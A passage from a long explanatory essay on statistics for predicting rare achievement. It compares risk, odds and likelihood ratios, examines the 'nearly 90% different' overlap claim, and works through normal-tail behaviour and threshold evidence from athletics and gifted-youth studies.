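| Likelihood ratio, trait absent | 0.73 | Odds in the whole population (608 to 99,392) | Odds without the trait (438 to 98,616) |
| Risk ratio | 41 | Probability without the trait (0.44%) | Probability with the trait (18%) |
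| Odds ratio | 49 | Odds without the trait (438 to 98,616) | Odds with the trait (170 to 776) |

Mixing up the rows gives wrong answers. For example, multiplying the overall base rate of 0.61% by the risk ratio of 41 gives 25% instead of 18%. The error is larger when people with the trait account for most of the outcomes. HLA-B27 carriers are about 100 times as likely as non-carriers to have ankylosing spondylitis. Multiplying the general prevalence of 0.5% by 100 would give carriers a 50% risk instead of the 5.6% shown in the previous section's table.

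The commonest misreading of an odds ratio is to treat it as a risk ratio. The Science review does this itself: it describes international juniors as 49 times as likely as other athletes to reach senior championships, and gives the odds ratio as the evidence. On the reconstruction they are 41 times as likely. If *p* is the outcome rate with the trait and *q* the rate without it, the two measures are related by

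odds ratio = risk ratio × (1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*).

The risk ratio and the odds ratio are nearly equal when the outcome is rare both among people with the trait and among people without it. Rarity in the whole population isn't enough. Only 0.6% of all the athletes become senior internationals, but 18% of the international juniors do, and that 18% accounts for nearly all of the gap between the risk ratio of 41 and the odds ratio of 49.

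The distortion appears in real counts of track and field athletes. *Successful Young Athletes Have Low Probability of Being Ranked Among the Best Senior Athletes* (Bezuglov, Emanov and colleagues, 2022) compared young athletes who had ranked in the world's top 50 for their age with those who had only ranked between 51st and 100th. The outcome was whether they ranked in the top 50 as seniors.

| Age group | Top 50 who succeeded | Ranked 51–100 who succeeded | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
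|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 19.3% | 6.7% | 2.86 | 3.30 |
| Under 20 | 30.7% | 10.7% | 2.86 | 3.69 |

The risk ratio for a top-50 ranking is the same at both ages. The odds ratio is higher at the older age only because success is more common among the older athletes, so comparing odds ratios would make the ranking look like a better predictor at that age. The two ratios differ much more when the outcome is very common. If 90% of one group and 50% of the other succeed, the odds ratio is 9 but the risk ratio is 1.8.

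(The risk ratio of 2.9 is also far below the 41 for international juniors, mostly because of the comparison group. Bezuglov and colleagues' less successful athletes were already among the hundred best in the world for their age, while the review's comparison group went all the way down to hobbyists.)

An odds ratio can mislead even someone who reads it correctly, because it combines the evidence from having a trait with the evidence from lacking it. For example, a trait shared by 99.2% of the people who succeed and 72% of those who don't has an odds ratio of about 49, the same as junior success. Having this trait multiplies the odds of success by only 1.4, while lacking it divides them by 36. The trait is therefore good for ruling people out and nearly useless for picking them, while junior success has the opposite strengths.

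Risk ratios have different weaknesses. They depend on whether the outcome is framed as success or failure. International juniors are 41 times as likely to succeed as other athletes, but only 18% less likely to fail (82.0% against 99.6%). The odds ratio is 49 for success and its reciprocal, 1/49, for failure. A risk ratio also may not carry over to another population. A ratio of 41 cannot hold where more than about 2.4% of people without the trait succeed, because the success rate among people with the trait would have to exceed 100%.

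A third weakness appears when researchers start from the outcome, as they often must when it is rare. Suppose they find all 608 senior internationals in the reconstruction and compare them with a random 10,000 of the athletes who didn't make it. About 78 of those 10,000 would have been international juniors. The new table has 170 successes and 78 failures among the international juniors, and 438 successes and 9,922 failures among the other athletes. The odds ratio is still 49, and the likelihood ratios are still 36 and 0.73, because they depend only on proportions within each outcome group. But 170 of the 248 juniors in the study succeeded, which gives an apparent success rate of 69% and an apparent risk ratio of 16. Both numbers result from leaving out about 90% of the failures. This kind of study can provide the likelihood ratio, but the base rate has to come from another source.

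### What "nearly 90% different" measures

The Science review's most quoted result is not a ratio of any of these kinds. It is that young and adult top performers are "nearly 90% different individuals". The team calculated this from the share of early performers who succeed later, *p*, and the share of later performers who had succeeded early, *r*:

overlap = *p* / [1 + *p* × (1 − *r*) / *r*].

The formula looks complicated but reduces to a simple count. In the cells of the table, *p* is *a*/(*a* + *b*) and (1 − *r*)/*r* is *c*/*a*. The denominator is therefore 1 + *c*/(*a* + *b*), which equals (*a* + *b* + *c*)/(*a* + *b*), and the whole expression becomes

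overlap = *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

The overlap between the two groups is the number of people in both divided by the number in at least one. It is 170/1,384, or 12.3%, in the reconstruction, compared with 13% in the review. Rounding in the 82% and 72% figures could explain the difference.

The overlap is lower than both of the percentages that go into it, unless one of them is 100%, because the denominator includes everyone who belonged to only one group. If half of all junior internationals became senior internationals, and half of all senior internationals had been junior ones, the two groups would be 67% different. Sport for Life's *90% of Elite Youth Performers Never Become Elite Adults* presents this percentage difference as a failure rate, but the failure rate for international juniors in the same review is 82%.

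A more serious limitation is that the formula omits *d*, the number of people in neither group. Without *d*, we can't know how often people who lack the trait succeed, so we have nothing to compare the early performers with. Changing only *d* while keeping the other three cells of the reconstruction fixed shows how much this matters.

| Athletes in neither group (*d*) | Overlap | Success rate, international juniors | Success rate, all others | Odds ratio |
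|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,999 | 12.3% | 18% | 18% | 1 |
| 98,616 | 12.3% | 18% | 0.44% | 49 |
| 998,616 | 12.3% | 18% | 0.044% | about 500 |

The same overlap is compatible with a trait that predicts nothing and with one that is ten times stronger than the published figure.

Ecologists have run into the same problem with this measure, which they call the Jaccard index and use to judge whether two species tend to live in the same places. *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* (Mainali, Slud and colleagues, 2022) shows that an index of 0.6 can mean a strong positive association or a strong negative one, depending on how common the species are. Suppose there are 100 sites. Two species that each occupy 80 of them must share at least 60, so their index is 60/100 even when they overlap as little as possible. Two species that each occupy 20 sites and share 15 also score 0.6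 (15/25), although they would be expected to share only 4 by chance.

Mainali and colleagues recommend an index based on the logarithm of the odds ratio. They used it to reanalyse plant records from 16 Tuscan islands. An earlier study using the Jaccard index had found that plant communities were more stable on the more isolated islands, which contradicted the standard theory. With the new index, the result reversed and agreed with the theory.

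Güllich and colleagues drew the mistaken inference themselves in 2023. From the small overlap between the two groups, their meta-analysis concluded that junior performance "cannot be a strong predictor of senior performance". That doesn't follow. The 2025 review is more careful. It states that the evidence "does not conflict" with the finding that early exceptional performers are more likely than the rest of the population to become exceptional adults, and it gives the right explanation, which is the size of the groups. In the reconstruction, international juniors succeed at a rate of 1 in 6 and the others at a rate of 1 in 226. But there are 105 times as many others, so they supply 438 of the successes and the juniors only 170. (The review's separate claim, that early and peak performance are negatively related among the very best adults, concerns differences *within* a group that has already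 succeeded.)

An overlap becomes informative once we know the sizes of the two groups, which determine its maximum and the value expected by chance. The review reports that the top 1% of children in cognitive ability and the top 5% of earners in their mid-thirties are "99% different people", an overlap of 1%. In a population of 100,000, there are 1,000 such children and 5,000 such earners. If all 1,000 children became top earners, the overlap would be 1,000/5,000, or 20%, so the groups would be 80% different even though high childhood ability guaranteed top earnings. If ability were unrelated to earnings, 5% of the children, or 50, would still become top earners. They would be 50 of the 5,950 people in at least one of the groups, an overlap of 0.8%.

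The reported 1% is therefore close to the chance value, but rounding makes it hard to interpret. An overlap anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5% rounds to 1%, which means that between 3% and 9% of the children became top earners, against 5% by chance. The true relationship could be negative, absent or moderately positive. The review's source for the earners is US Census Bureau income tables, which don't record childhood test scores, so the share of earners who had been top-scoring children was presumably estimated rather than counted.

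The same method changes the meaning of two other results in the review. The review reports that graduates of elite British schools, about 1% of the population, and the top 5% of earners are 92% different people. For graduates of elite American universities, about 5% of the population, the figure is 85%.

| Early group, compared with the top 5% of earners | Overlap by chance | Highest possible overlap | Reported overlap | Implied share who become top earners |
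|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% in childhood ability | 0.8% | 20% | 1% | 3–9% |
| Elite school graduates (about 1%) | 0.8% | 20% | 8% | 42–47% |
| Elite university graduates (about 5%) | 2.6% | 100% | 15% | 25–27% |

If the group sizes are right, more than four in ten of the elite school graduates became top earners, which is hard to guess from "92% different". They were roughly ten times as likely as everyone else to become top earners, compared with roughly seven times for the university graduates. The association is stronger for the schools even though their overlap is smaller.

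In the championship data, the overlap expected by chance is 0.4%, and the maximum possible is 64% because there are only 608 senior places for 946 juniors. The actual overlap is 12–13%, over thirty times the chance value. The 2023 meta-analysis points out that the athletes at one senior championship may include finalists and medallists from about 30 earlier junior championships, so most of those juniors would miss out even if selectors could predict perfectly.

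The choice of outcome also affects what a low overlap means. A top-5% salary, which the review treats only as a proxy, is a narrow measure of what gifted children achieve. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females four decades later* (2014) followed 1,650 people who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at thirteen. About four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university and 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. The study describes these accomplishments as far above what base rates would predict, although more than 90% of the group had reached neither position.

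## Traits that come in degrees, and why the top tail differs from the average

Some traits are either present or absent, such as a squad place, a gene variant or a junior championship. Height, test scores and running speed come in degrees, so putting them in a four-cell table requires a cut-off. The choice of cut-off matters a great deal, because two groups with nearly the same average can have very different shares of the highest scorers. A trait that predicts success well can also fail to pick out the very best.

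### The normal distribution

Many measured traits, such as the heights of adult men, roughly follow a *normal distribution*, the symmetrical bell curve that arises when many small, independent influences add up. Two numbers, the mean and the *standard deviation* (SD), describe it completely. The SD measures how widely scores spread around the mean. A score of +2 is two SDs above the mean, which for IQ (mean 100, SD 15) is 130.

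The height of the normal curve at a score of *z* is proportional to exp(−*z*²/2). Because *z* is squared, the curve drops by a larger factor with each further step above the mean. About 1 person in 6 scores above +1, 1 in 44 above +2, 1 in 741 above +3 and 1 in 31,600 above +4. About one in seven of the people above +1 are also above +2, but only one in 43 of those above +3 are also above +4. This increasingly steep proportional drop causes most of the peculiarities of the *top tail*, the part of the distribution far above the mean.

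### Small average differences grow in the tail

Suppose two groups have the same spread, but the mean of group B is half an SD higher than the mean of group A. The difference is modest. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one from group B has the higher score only 64% of the time. Among high scorers the gap is much wider:

| Cut-off (in SDs above A's mean) | Share of A above it | Share of B above it | Ratio |
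|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 1.9 |
| +2 | 2.28% | 6.68% | 2.9 |
| +3 | 0.135% | 0.621% | 4.6 |
| +4 | 0.0032% | 0.0233% | 7.3 |

To pass +4, a member of A must be 4 SDs above the group's own mean, while a member of B needs only 3.5. That last half SD excludes a larger proportion of people the further out it lies. Dividing the height of one curve by the height of the other gives

exp(−(*z* − 0.5)²/2) / exp(−*z*²/2) = exp(0.5*z* − 0.125),

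so each additional SD multiplies the ratio of heights by exp(0.5), or 1.65. The ratio of shares above a cut-off grows a little more slowly, but approaches the same rate.

The likelihood ratio for an exact score is the height of the distribution curve at that score for people who reach the outcome, divided by the height for people who don't. This ratio changes with the score, so quoting a single one hides how much stronger the evidence is from a very high score than from a fairly high one.

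These ratios depend heavily on assuming that A and B have equal spread. In the next table, A still has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, but B varies.

| Group B | Ratio above +1 | Above +2 | Above +3 | Above +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean +0.5, SD 1 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Mean 0, SD 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Mean +0.5, SD 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 23 |
| Mean +0.5, SD 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

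Two groups with the same mean can differ more than fourfold in the share of their members above +4 if one group's SD is 10% larger. When B has the higher mean but the smaller SD, its lead peaks and then shrinks. The two shares are equal at +5, and beyond that the group with the lower mean has the larger share. Far enough out, a larger SD always outweighs a higher mean. Inferring a difference among the most extreme people from a difference in averages therefore requires fairly precise estimates of both SDs.

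### A trait that correlates 0.4 with the outcome

More often there is one population, and the question is how a trait relates to an outcome within it. The usual measure is the *correlation*, *r*, which is 0 when two variables have no linear relationship and 1 when one is an exact, rising straight-line function of the other. Suppose trait and achievement are both normal with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and that

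achievement = *r* × trait + √(1 − *r*²) × everything else,

where "everything else" is also normal, with an SD of 1, and unrelated to the trait. The square root keeps the SD of achievement at 1.

Let the correlation be 0.4, and let the outcome be a level of achievement that only 1 person in 1,000 reaches, which means a score above +3.09. In a million people, there are 1,000 achievers, distributed like this:

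| Score on the trait | People | Achievers | Chance of reaching the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 500,000 | 72 | 0.014% |
| 0 to +1 | 341,300 | 281 | 0.08% |
| +1 to +2 | 135,900 | 407 | 0.3% |
| +2 to +3 | 21,400 | 203 | 0.9% |
| Above +3 | 1,350 | 37 | 2.7% |

People more than three standard deviations above the mean make up 0.135% of the population but 3.7% of achievers, so they are 27 times as likely as the average person to reach the outcome. Yet 97% of them don't reach it, and 96% of achievers score lower than they do. The average achiever is 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, which would be 120 on an IQ scale, and 7% of achievers are below the population mean.

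The chance of success rises with each row of the table. Two-thirds of the achievers still score between 0 and +2, because that range contains 477,000 people and only 1,350 score above +3. Someone who met only the achievers might therefore wrongly conclude that a very high score is unimportant.

The multiple of 27 assumes a correlation of 0.4. It would be about 7 for a correlation of 0.2 and about 85 for a correlation of 0.6. For cognitive ability, 0.4 is towards the high end of what researchers find. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), which used four representative American and British cohorts, reports that ability in youth explained between 0.2% and 26% of the variance in later outcomes, equivalent to correlations of about 0.04 to 0.5. For creative achievement, the review *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (2021) cites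 a meta-analytic correlation of 0.16, or 0.21 after a correction for unreliable measurement, so the multiple there is closer to 7.

### Regression to the mean

In the equation for achievement, "everything else" averages zero at every level of the trait, so the expected achievement of a person with a trait score of *x* is *r* × *x*. With a correlation of 0.4, people at +3 on the trait average +1.2 on achievement. This is an example of *regression to the mean*, in which people who are extreme on one variable are, on average, less extreme on any variable imperfectly correlated with it.

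Regression to the mean works in both directions. People who score +3 on achievement average +1.2 on the trait, so the lower average doesn't have to mean that something is holding high scorers back. The same thing happens when people take a test twice. If the two sittings correlate 0.8, people who scored +3 the first time will average +2.4 the second time, even if nobody's ability has changed. Their first scores were high partly because of ability and partly because they had a good day, and only the ability carries over.

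### Why the tails come apart

Gregory Lewis's essay *Why the tails come apart* (2014) describes a related pattern, in which the people who rank highest on a trait that predicts success are often not the most successful. The tennis players with the fastest serves are very good, but they aren't the best of their time. The average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but many thousands of taller American men don't play in the league. One explanation is that too much of a helpful trait does harm, for instance because very tall players are less agile. Lewis accepts that such trade-offs are probably common, but he thinks the pattern is too widespread for a separate trade-off to explain each case.

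His general explanation uses a toy model in which wealth is the sum of two equally important, independent, normally distributed traits, intelligence and conscientiousness, so more intelligence always helps. A population large enough to have ten people above +4 standard deviations on intelligence will have about 420 between +3 and +4. For simplicity, we can count the first group as +4 and the second as +3. The most conscientious of the ten will typically be at about +1.5, for a total of 5.5. The most conscientious of the 420 will typically be at about +3, for a total of 6. The richest person therefore probably comes from the less intelligent group, even though the more intelligent group is a point richer on average.

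How many of the top performers come from a group depends on the group's size as well as its average ability. A commenter on the essay estimated that the ten best basketball players among the 1,000 tallest Americans aged 20 to 34 would be roughly as good as the ten best among the next 100,000 tallest. The first group is about four inches taller on average, but the second is a hundred times as large.

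Lewis also gives a geometric version of the argument, but mistakenly uses R², the square of the correlation, as the slope that links the two variables. With an R² of 0.5, someone at +4 on a factor would then be expected to reach only +2 on the outcome, a level that about 1 in 40 people reach. The correct slope is the correlation itself, since R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the factor explains. If R² is 0.5, the correlation is √0.5, or 0.71, and the expected outcome is +2.8, which about 1 in 430 people reach.

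Lewis's own toy model gives the right answer. In it, intelligence explains half the variance of wealth, so R² is 0.5. Wealth is the sum of two independent scores, each with an SD of 1, so its SD is √2, or 1.41. Someone at +4 on intelligence and 0 on conscientiousness has a total of 4. Dividing by 1.41 puts them 2.8 SDs above the mean in wealth. Using R² as the slope makes regression to the mean look much stronger than it is, especially when the correlation is weak. With a correlation of 0.4, the slope would be 0.16 instead of 0.4.

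The person with the highest trait score is still the best single guess for who will have the highest outcome, although in a large population that guess is usually wrong. Lewis points out that someone who is 6 feet 11 is a better bet at basketball than someone who is 6 feet 4, if height is all we know. For two people picked at random, the chance that the one with the higher trait score also has the higher outcome is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, which is 63% for a correlation of 0.4 and 75% for 0.71.

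Two measures of the same outcome can also disagree about which cases rank highest. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander applies Lewis's argument to happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries come first when people report how much positive emotion they feel. The choice of measure can decide which country comes first, though it hardly matters when comparing a happy country with a miserable one. Rare outcomes are usually defined by the top of some scale, so a predictor's apparent performance may depend heavily on which scale the researcher picked.

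### Raising both cut-offs together

Suppose someone is above a cut-off on the trait. How likely are they to be above the same cut-off on the outcome? With a correlation of 0.4, the answers are:

| Cut-off on both | Base rate | Chance for those above it on the trait | Multiple of the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 15.9% | 34% | 2.1 |
| +2 | 2.3% | 13% | 5.6 |
| +3 | 0.135% | 3.4% | 25 |
| +4 | 0.0032% | 0.6% | 190 |

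Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.4 with achievement, and the same cut-off, in SDs above average, applies to both. As the cut-off rises, the chance that a person exactly at the cut-off on the trait also reaches it in achievement falls towards zero, but the ratio of that chance to the base rate grows without limit. A person at +4 on the trait gets 0.4 × 4, or 1.6, of the achievement they need. The other 2.4 must come from everything else, which contributes with an SD of only 0.92, so they need to be 2.6 SDs above average in everything else. With a cut-off of +1, a person at +1 on the trait would need to be only 0.65 SDs above average in everything else. This requirement is always about 0.65 times the cut-off, so meeting it becomes rarer as the cut-off rises. But a person about whom we know nothing must be the full cut-off above average, and the chance of that shrinks much faster.

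A stronger correlation slows the fall but doesn't stop it. With a correlation of 0.9, the chance is 73% at +1, 45% at +3 and 33% at +4. Statisticians call two variables *asymptotically independent* when this chance shrinks toward zero at ever more extreme levels. *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* (2014) traces the result to a 1960 paper by Sibuya, which showed that it holds for two normal variables whenever their correlation is below 1. *Non-linear dependences in finance* (2013) says that strongly correlated variables can be "nearly independent in the extremes", a phrase that can mislead here. A trait can be asymptotically independent of the outcome and still raise the odds of success almost two-hundredfold. If the two really were independent, the multiple in the last column would be 1 in every row.

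### When the distributions are not normal

The calculations above can still hold when the outcome is skewed, because they depend only on how people rank on the trait and the outcome. Incomes and publication counts are far from normally distributed, but converting income from euros to a bell-shaped scale doesn't change who the top 0.1% of earners are. The calculations do assume that the two sets of ranks are related as they would be for two correlated normal variables, and that assumption can fail, especially in the tails.

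The ratio between two groups can also stop growing further into the tail. If both groups follow a double-exponential distribution, whose tails fall by the same factor with every step, a difference of half an SD between their means gives a ratio of 2.0 at +1, +2, +3 and +4 SD. If the tails are heavier still, as they are for wealth, the ratio eventually shrinks towards 1.

Joint extremes can also be far more common than the normal model predicts. *Robust Estimation of Bivariate Tail Dependence Coefficient* (2014) contrasts the normal model with one that has fat joint tails. The standard example of a fat-tailed model is Student's *t* distribution, which behaves as though each case had its own volatility that magnifies both variables at once. With a correlation of 0.4 and four degrees of freedom (fairly fat tails), the chance of an extreme outcome given an equally extreme trait levels off at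 about 20% as the cutoff for "extreme" rises, instead of falling to zero as it does in the normal model. For example, stock market sectors that move fairly separately in ordinary times crash together. *Multivariate extreme value theory* (2024) calls the difference between the models "fundamental", but the correlation doesn't show it, because it is 0.4 in both.

When an outcome is a sum of parts, the top cases tend to be those with the highest values of the part with the heaviest tail. A commenter on Lewis's essay simulated a trait with extremely heavy tails (a Cauchy distribution) and added normally distributed noise. The case with the highest trait score then very reliably had the highest outcome. Lewis correctly replied that the trait varied over several orders of magnitude while the noise did not, so the scatter plot was virtually a straight line. The reverse case matters more for people.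 If ability is normally distributed but luck has a heavy tail, the most extreme successes will be due mostly to luck.

### Does ability stop mattering above a threshold?

The *threshold hypothesis* is the claim that more ability helps up to a point and makes no difference beyond it. The popular version puts that point at an IQ of about 120, which roughly 9% of people exceed. The normal model can't test this, because it assumes that the chance of success keeps rising. But it does show why the hypothesis is tempting, because even without a threshold, most people with the highest levels of the trait fail and most achievers have lower levels.

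A good test needs large numbers of very able people and a measure that can tell them apart. The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes its design. Children who scored in the top 3% on an ordinary school test could take the SAT, a college entrance exam, at 12 or 13, four or five years early. Very able children bunch near the maximum score on ordinary school tests, but their SAT scores spread out as widely as those of high-school students. The first cohort (2,188 people) was roughly the top 1 in 100, the second (778) the top 1 in 200, and the third (501) the top 1 in 10,000.

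Twenty years after taking the SAT, 30% of participants who had scored at least 500 on the mathematical or verbal section had a doctorate (including law and medical degrees), compared with 50% of those who had scored at least 700. The lower score marks the top 1 in 200 and the higher one the top 1 in 10,000, so the share with doctorates kept rising well above an IQ of 120. The increase is modest, though, given that the higher score is fifty times as rare.

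Lubinski and Benbow, in *Intellectual Precocity* (2020), examine differences within the top 1%. They divided more than 2,300 participants into quartiles by their combined SAT score at 13 and compared their records more than 25 years later. The top quartile was well ahead of the bottom quartile in doctorates, scientific and literary publications, patents and incomes in the top 5%. Even the bottom quartile was far above the general population, in which about 1% of people hold a patent and fewer than 2% have a doctorate.

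In the normal model with a correlation of 0.4 and no threshold, an outcome that 1% of the population reaches would be reached by about 7% of the bottom quartile of the gifted group and 12% of the top quartile. With 575 people in each quartile, that is about 38 successes against 69, a clear difference. With 50 people in each, it is 3 against 6, which could easily be chance. A small study of gifted people will therefore often find no benefit from extra ability even when there is one. Lubinski and Benbow make the same complaint about older research and argue that a proper test needs a hard enough exam, a large sample, rare outcomes and decades of follow-up.

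*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* examined 1,586 SMPY participants and found that the share with a patent or scientific publication rose with SAT mathematics score at 13, whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. This is evidence against explaining the gap by saying that a high score only gets people into graduate school, after which ability makes no difference.

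The gains at the very top look smaller for some outcomes. *Intellectual Precocity* gives results for two groups in the top 1 in 10,000, 320 people from SMPY and 259 from a similar programme at Duke University:

| Outcome | Top 1 in 10,000, SMPY | Top 1 in 10,000, Duke |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% |
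| At least one grant from the National Science Foundation | 6% | 4% |

The Duke group's tenure rate is hardly higher than the 4.1% that *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* reported for the top 1% in mathematics, although the Duke group was a hundred times as select. The comparison is rough because the definitions of a research university may differ and the top-1% group was older, so it had had more time to earn tenure. Still, it suggests that the chance of reaching some careers rises only slightly with ability within the top 1%.

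SMPY has other limits. Its participants volunteered for a talent search, and the first cohort came mostly from around Baltimore. Their families probably differed from average families in other ways besides their children's scores, so comparisons with the general population exaggerate what the test score adds. The base rates are also rough. The 2006 paper gives 1% for doctorates and concludes that the highest scorers earned them at 50 times the normal rate, but the 2020 paper gives "under 2%", which could lower the multiple to just over 25. Comparisons within the top 1% avoid most of these problems. According to *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, researchers have also replicated the findings in random samples of gifted people.

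A more serious objection is that SMPY helped the children it was studying. Erik Hoel, quoted in a reader's comment on the Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter, points out that 95% of participants in one SMPY study had some form of academic acceleration. If the highest scorers got the most help, the help could account for part of their lead. There is some evidence that help matters, since SMPY participants who had more science and mathematics opportunities before college went on to more doctorates, publications and patents, even after researchers partly adjusted for mathematical ability. The objection weakens the case that ability *caused* the success, but it is less of a problem for using the score as a predictor, at least where schools treat high scorers in a similar way.

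Evidence from the whole range of ability supports the same conclusion. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* followed 48,558 people and found no threshold beyond which higher scores stopped helping. It also found that curved relationships explained on average only 0.1% more of the variance in outcomes than straight lines did. This second result is weaker evidence than it sounds. If ability had a slope of 0.2 up to an IQ of 120 and no effect above it, allowing for that bend would still explain only about 0.1% more of the variance, because 91% of people are below it. The direct search for a threshold is better evidence, since about 4,400 people in a sample of that size should have IQs above 120.

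Some studies find thresholds, mostly for performance on creativity tests. *Does IQ predict outcomes only on the "left" side* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) describes a 2013 study by Jauk and colleagues in which higher IQ no longer predicted more ideas above an IQ of about 85, or more original ideas above about 100. The study found no threshold for creative achievement. In their own data, Erceg and colleagues found one clear plateau, in people's ratings of themselves as employees. These ratings correlated 0.46 with IQ among people with IQs below 92, but only about 0.04 among those above 108. For income and school grades, the correlation was slightly higher in the high-IQ group than in the others. All correlations within such narrow bands tend to be low because the people in them differ so little in IQ. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*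 concludes that the studies supporting a creativity threshold are often small and disagree about where it lies, while several larger ones find none.

The same review describes a milder version of the hypothesis, in which ability is necessary for creative achievement but not sufficient. The evidence is that people with below-average scores in childhood rarely become creative achievers, while many with high scores don't either. An ordinary correlation produces the same pattern. In the example with a correlation of 0.4, only 7% of achievers are below average on the trait, so a study of ten achievers would have almost an even chance of including none who are below average. The trait would then look necessary only because the sample was small.

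*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the cognitive test scores of 59,000 Swedish men at military conscription with their later wages. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. The University of Amsterdam (2023) quotes the explanation that luck probably plays a major role, along with social background, and notes that the study covered only Swedish men and only cognitive skills.

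This result concerns the average ability of people who earn a given amount, which is the reverse of the average earnings of people with a given ability. A plateau in the first is compatible with no plateau in the second. Suppose success is the sum of ability, which is normal with an SD of 1, and luck, which is double-exponential, so that each further unit of good luck is 2.7 times as rare as the last. Among people at a high level of success *y*, the relative number with ability *x* is then proportional to

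exp(−*x*²/2) × exp(−(*y* − *x*)).

The term in *y* is the same for everyone at that level, so it cancels. The remaining term, exp(*x* − *x*²/2), is a normal curve centred on +1. However high the level of success, the average ability of the people who reach it stays at +1, as in the Swedish data, and the most successful people in this model are those with the most luck. But an extra SD of ability still multiplies a person's chance of reaching a given high level of success by 2.7, whether they start at 0 or at +3.

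The plateau may not be general either. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a preliminary paper, repeated the analysis with Finnish military tests and earnings between ages 35 and 45. The Finnish results closely resemble the Swedish ones for the lower 90% of earners. Above that, average ability keeps rising in Finland, and rises faster near the top. Of Finnish men in the top 1% of earners, 29% had scored in the highest of nine ability bands, while in Sweden the share in the highest band falls steeply above the 97th percentile of earnings. Terviö calls the reason for the difference a mystery. The Finnish data record every wage in the top 1% as the same amount, but this is unlikely to have created the rise, because it would tend to flatten the curve.

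Terviö also looked at average earnings by level of ability, which is the direction that matters for prediction. Earnings rose with ability across the whole range of scores, and more steeply near the top. He cites similar Finnish research on patents, in which about 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of men below the median.

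## Testing a predictor against failures and counterexamples

About 93% of the Finnish men with the highest reasoning scores never became inventors, so anyone who doubts that the test predicts invention can easily find exceptions. How much an exception counts against a claim depends on how many exceptions the claim would lead us to expect.

### What one exception can refute

A trait is not necessary for an outcome if even one person reaches the outcome without it, and not sufficient if even one person has the trait but misses the outcome. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton gives examples of both in Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* (2018). The physicist Richard Feynman won a Nobel Prize, although his reported IQ was too low for Mensa, a society for people in the top 2%. Marilyn vos Savant once held the Guinness record for the highest IQ, but she is best known for a magazine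 column.

Neither case contradicts the claim that a high IQ makes a Nobel Prize more likely. If the claim is true, we should still expect some people with a high IQ not to win and some people without one to win, just as 388 squad members didn't turn professional and 8 players from outside the squad did.

Exceptions can still count against a claim that a trait is nearly necessary. Suppose the claim is that 95% of laureates have the trait. If two laureates picked at random both lack it, the claim is doubtful, because the chance of that would be only 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400, if the claim were true. But critics don't pick Feynman at random. They search the whole list of laureates for low scores, and in a list of 500, about 25 would lack the trait even if the claim were true, so finding two of them is no evidence against it.

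### Counting the successes each hypothesis predicts

A fair test involves working out how many successes each hypothesis predicts, then calculating how probable the observed number is under each. Dividing one probability by the other gives a likelihood ratio that compares two hypotheses about the trait rather than two outcomes for a person.

Suppose researchers select 1,528 children who have a trait, and none of them reaches an outcome that 1 person in 100,000 reaches. One hypothesis is that the trait multiplies the chance by 50, and the other is that it does nothing. (The base rate and the multiplier are illustrative, not estimates for any real prize.)

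If the trait multiplies the chance by 50, each child's chance of success is 50 in 100,000, or 0.0005. The expected number of successes is 1,528 × 0.0005, or 0.76. If the children's outcomes are independent, the chance that none succeeds is 0.9995^1,528, or about 47%. If the trait has no effect, the expected number is 0.015 and the chance of no successes is about 98%.

Seeing none therefore favours "no effect" by 98 to 47, or about two to one. Someone who began with even odds should now give "no effect" a probability of 68%, but someone who began at ten to one for the fiftyfold effect should still favour it by nearly five to one.

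A single success would have been much stronger evidence in the other direction. Its probability is 36% with the fiftyfold effect and 1.5% without it, a ratio of about 24 to one. When an outcome is this rare, a small group with a trait that predicts it well will often contain no successes, but a small group with a useless trait will hardly ever contain any.

The strength of a null result depends heavily on the inputs. With 1,528 children and no successes:

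| Base rate | Multiplier | Expected successes | Chance of none | Ratio favouring "no effect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 0.08 | 93% | 1.08 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.15 | 86% | 1.15 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 0.76 | 47% | 2.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1.5 | 22% | 4.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 7.6 | 0.05% | 1,800 |

In the last row the outcome is ten times as common as in the illustration, and finding no successes would almost rule out the fiftyfold effect. Researchers who can't find more people with the trait can therefore learn more by counting a more common outcome. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel, 2016) followed Duke University's 259 very high scorers to age 40. About 23 of them held a patent, compared with the two or three expected if the scores had no predictive value. Lubinski and Benbow also recommend counting several kinds of outcome, because exceptional ability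 can lead to different kinds of success and any single measure will miss much of it.

### Terman's gifted children
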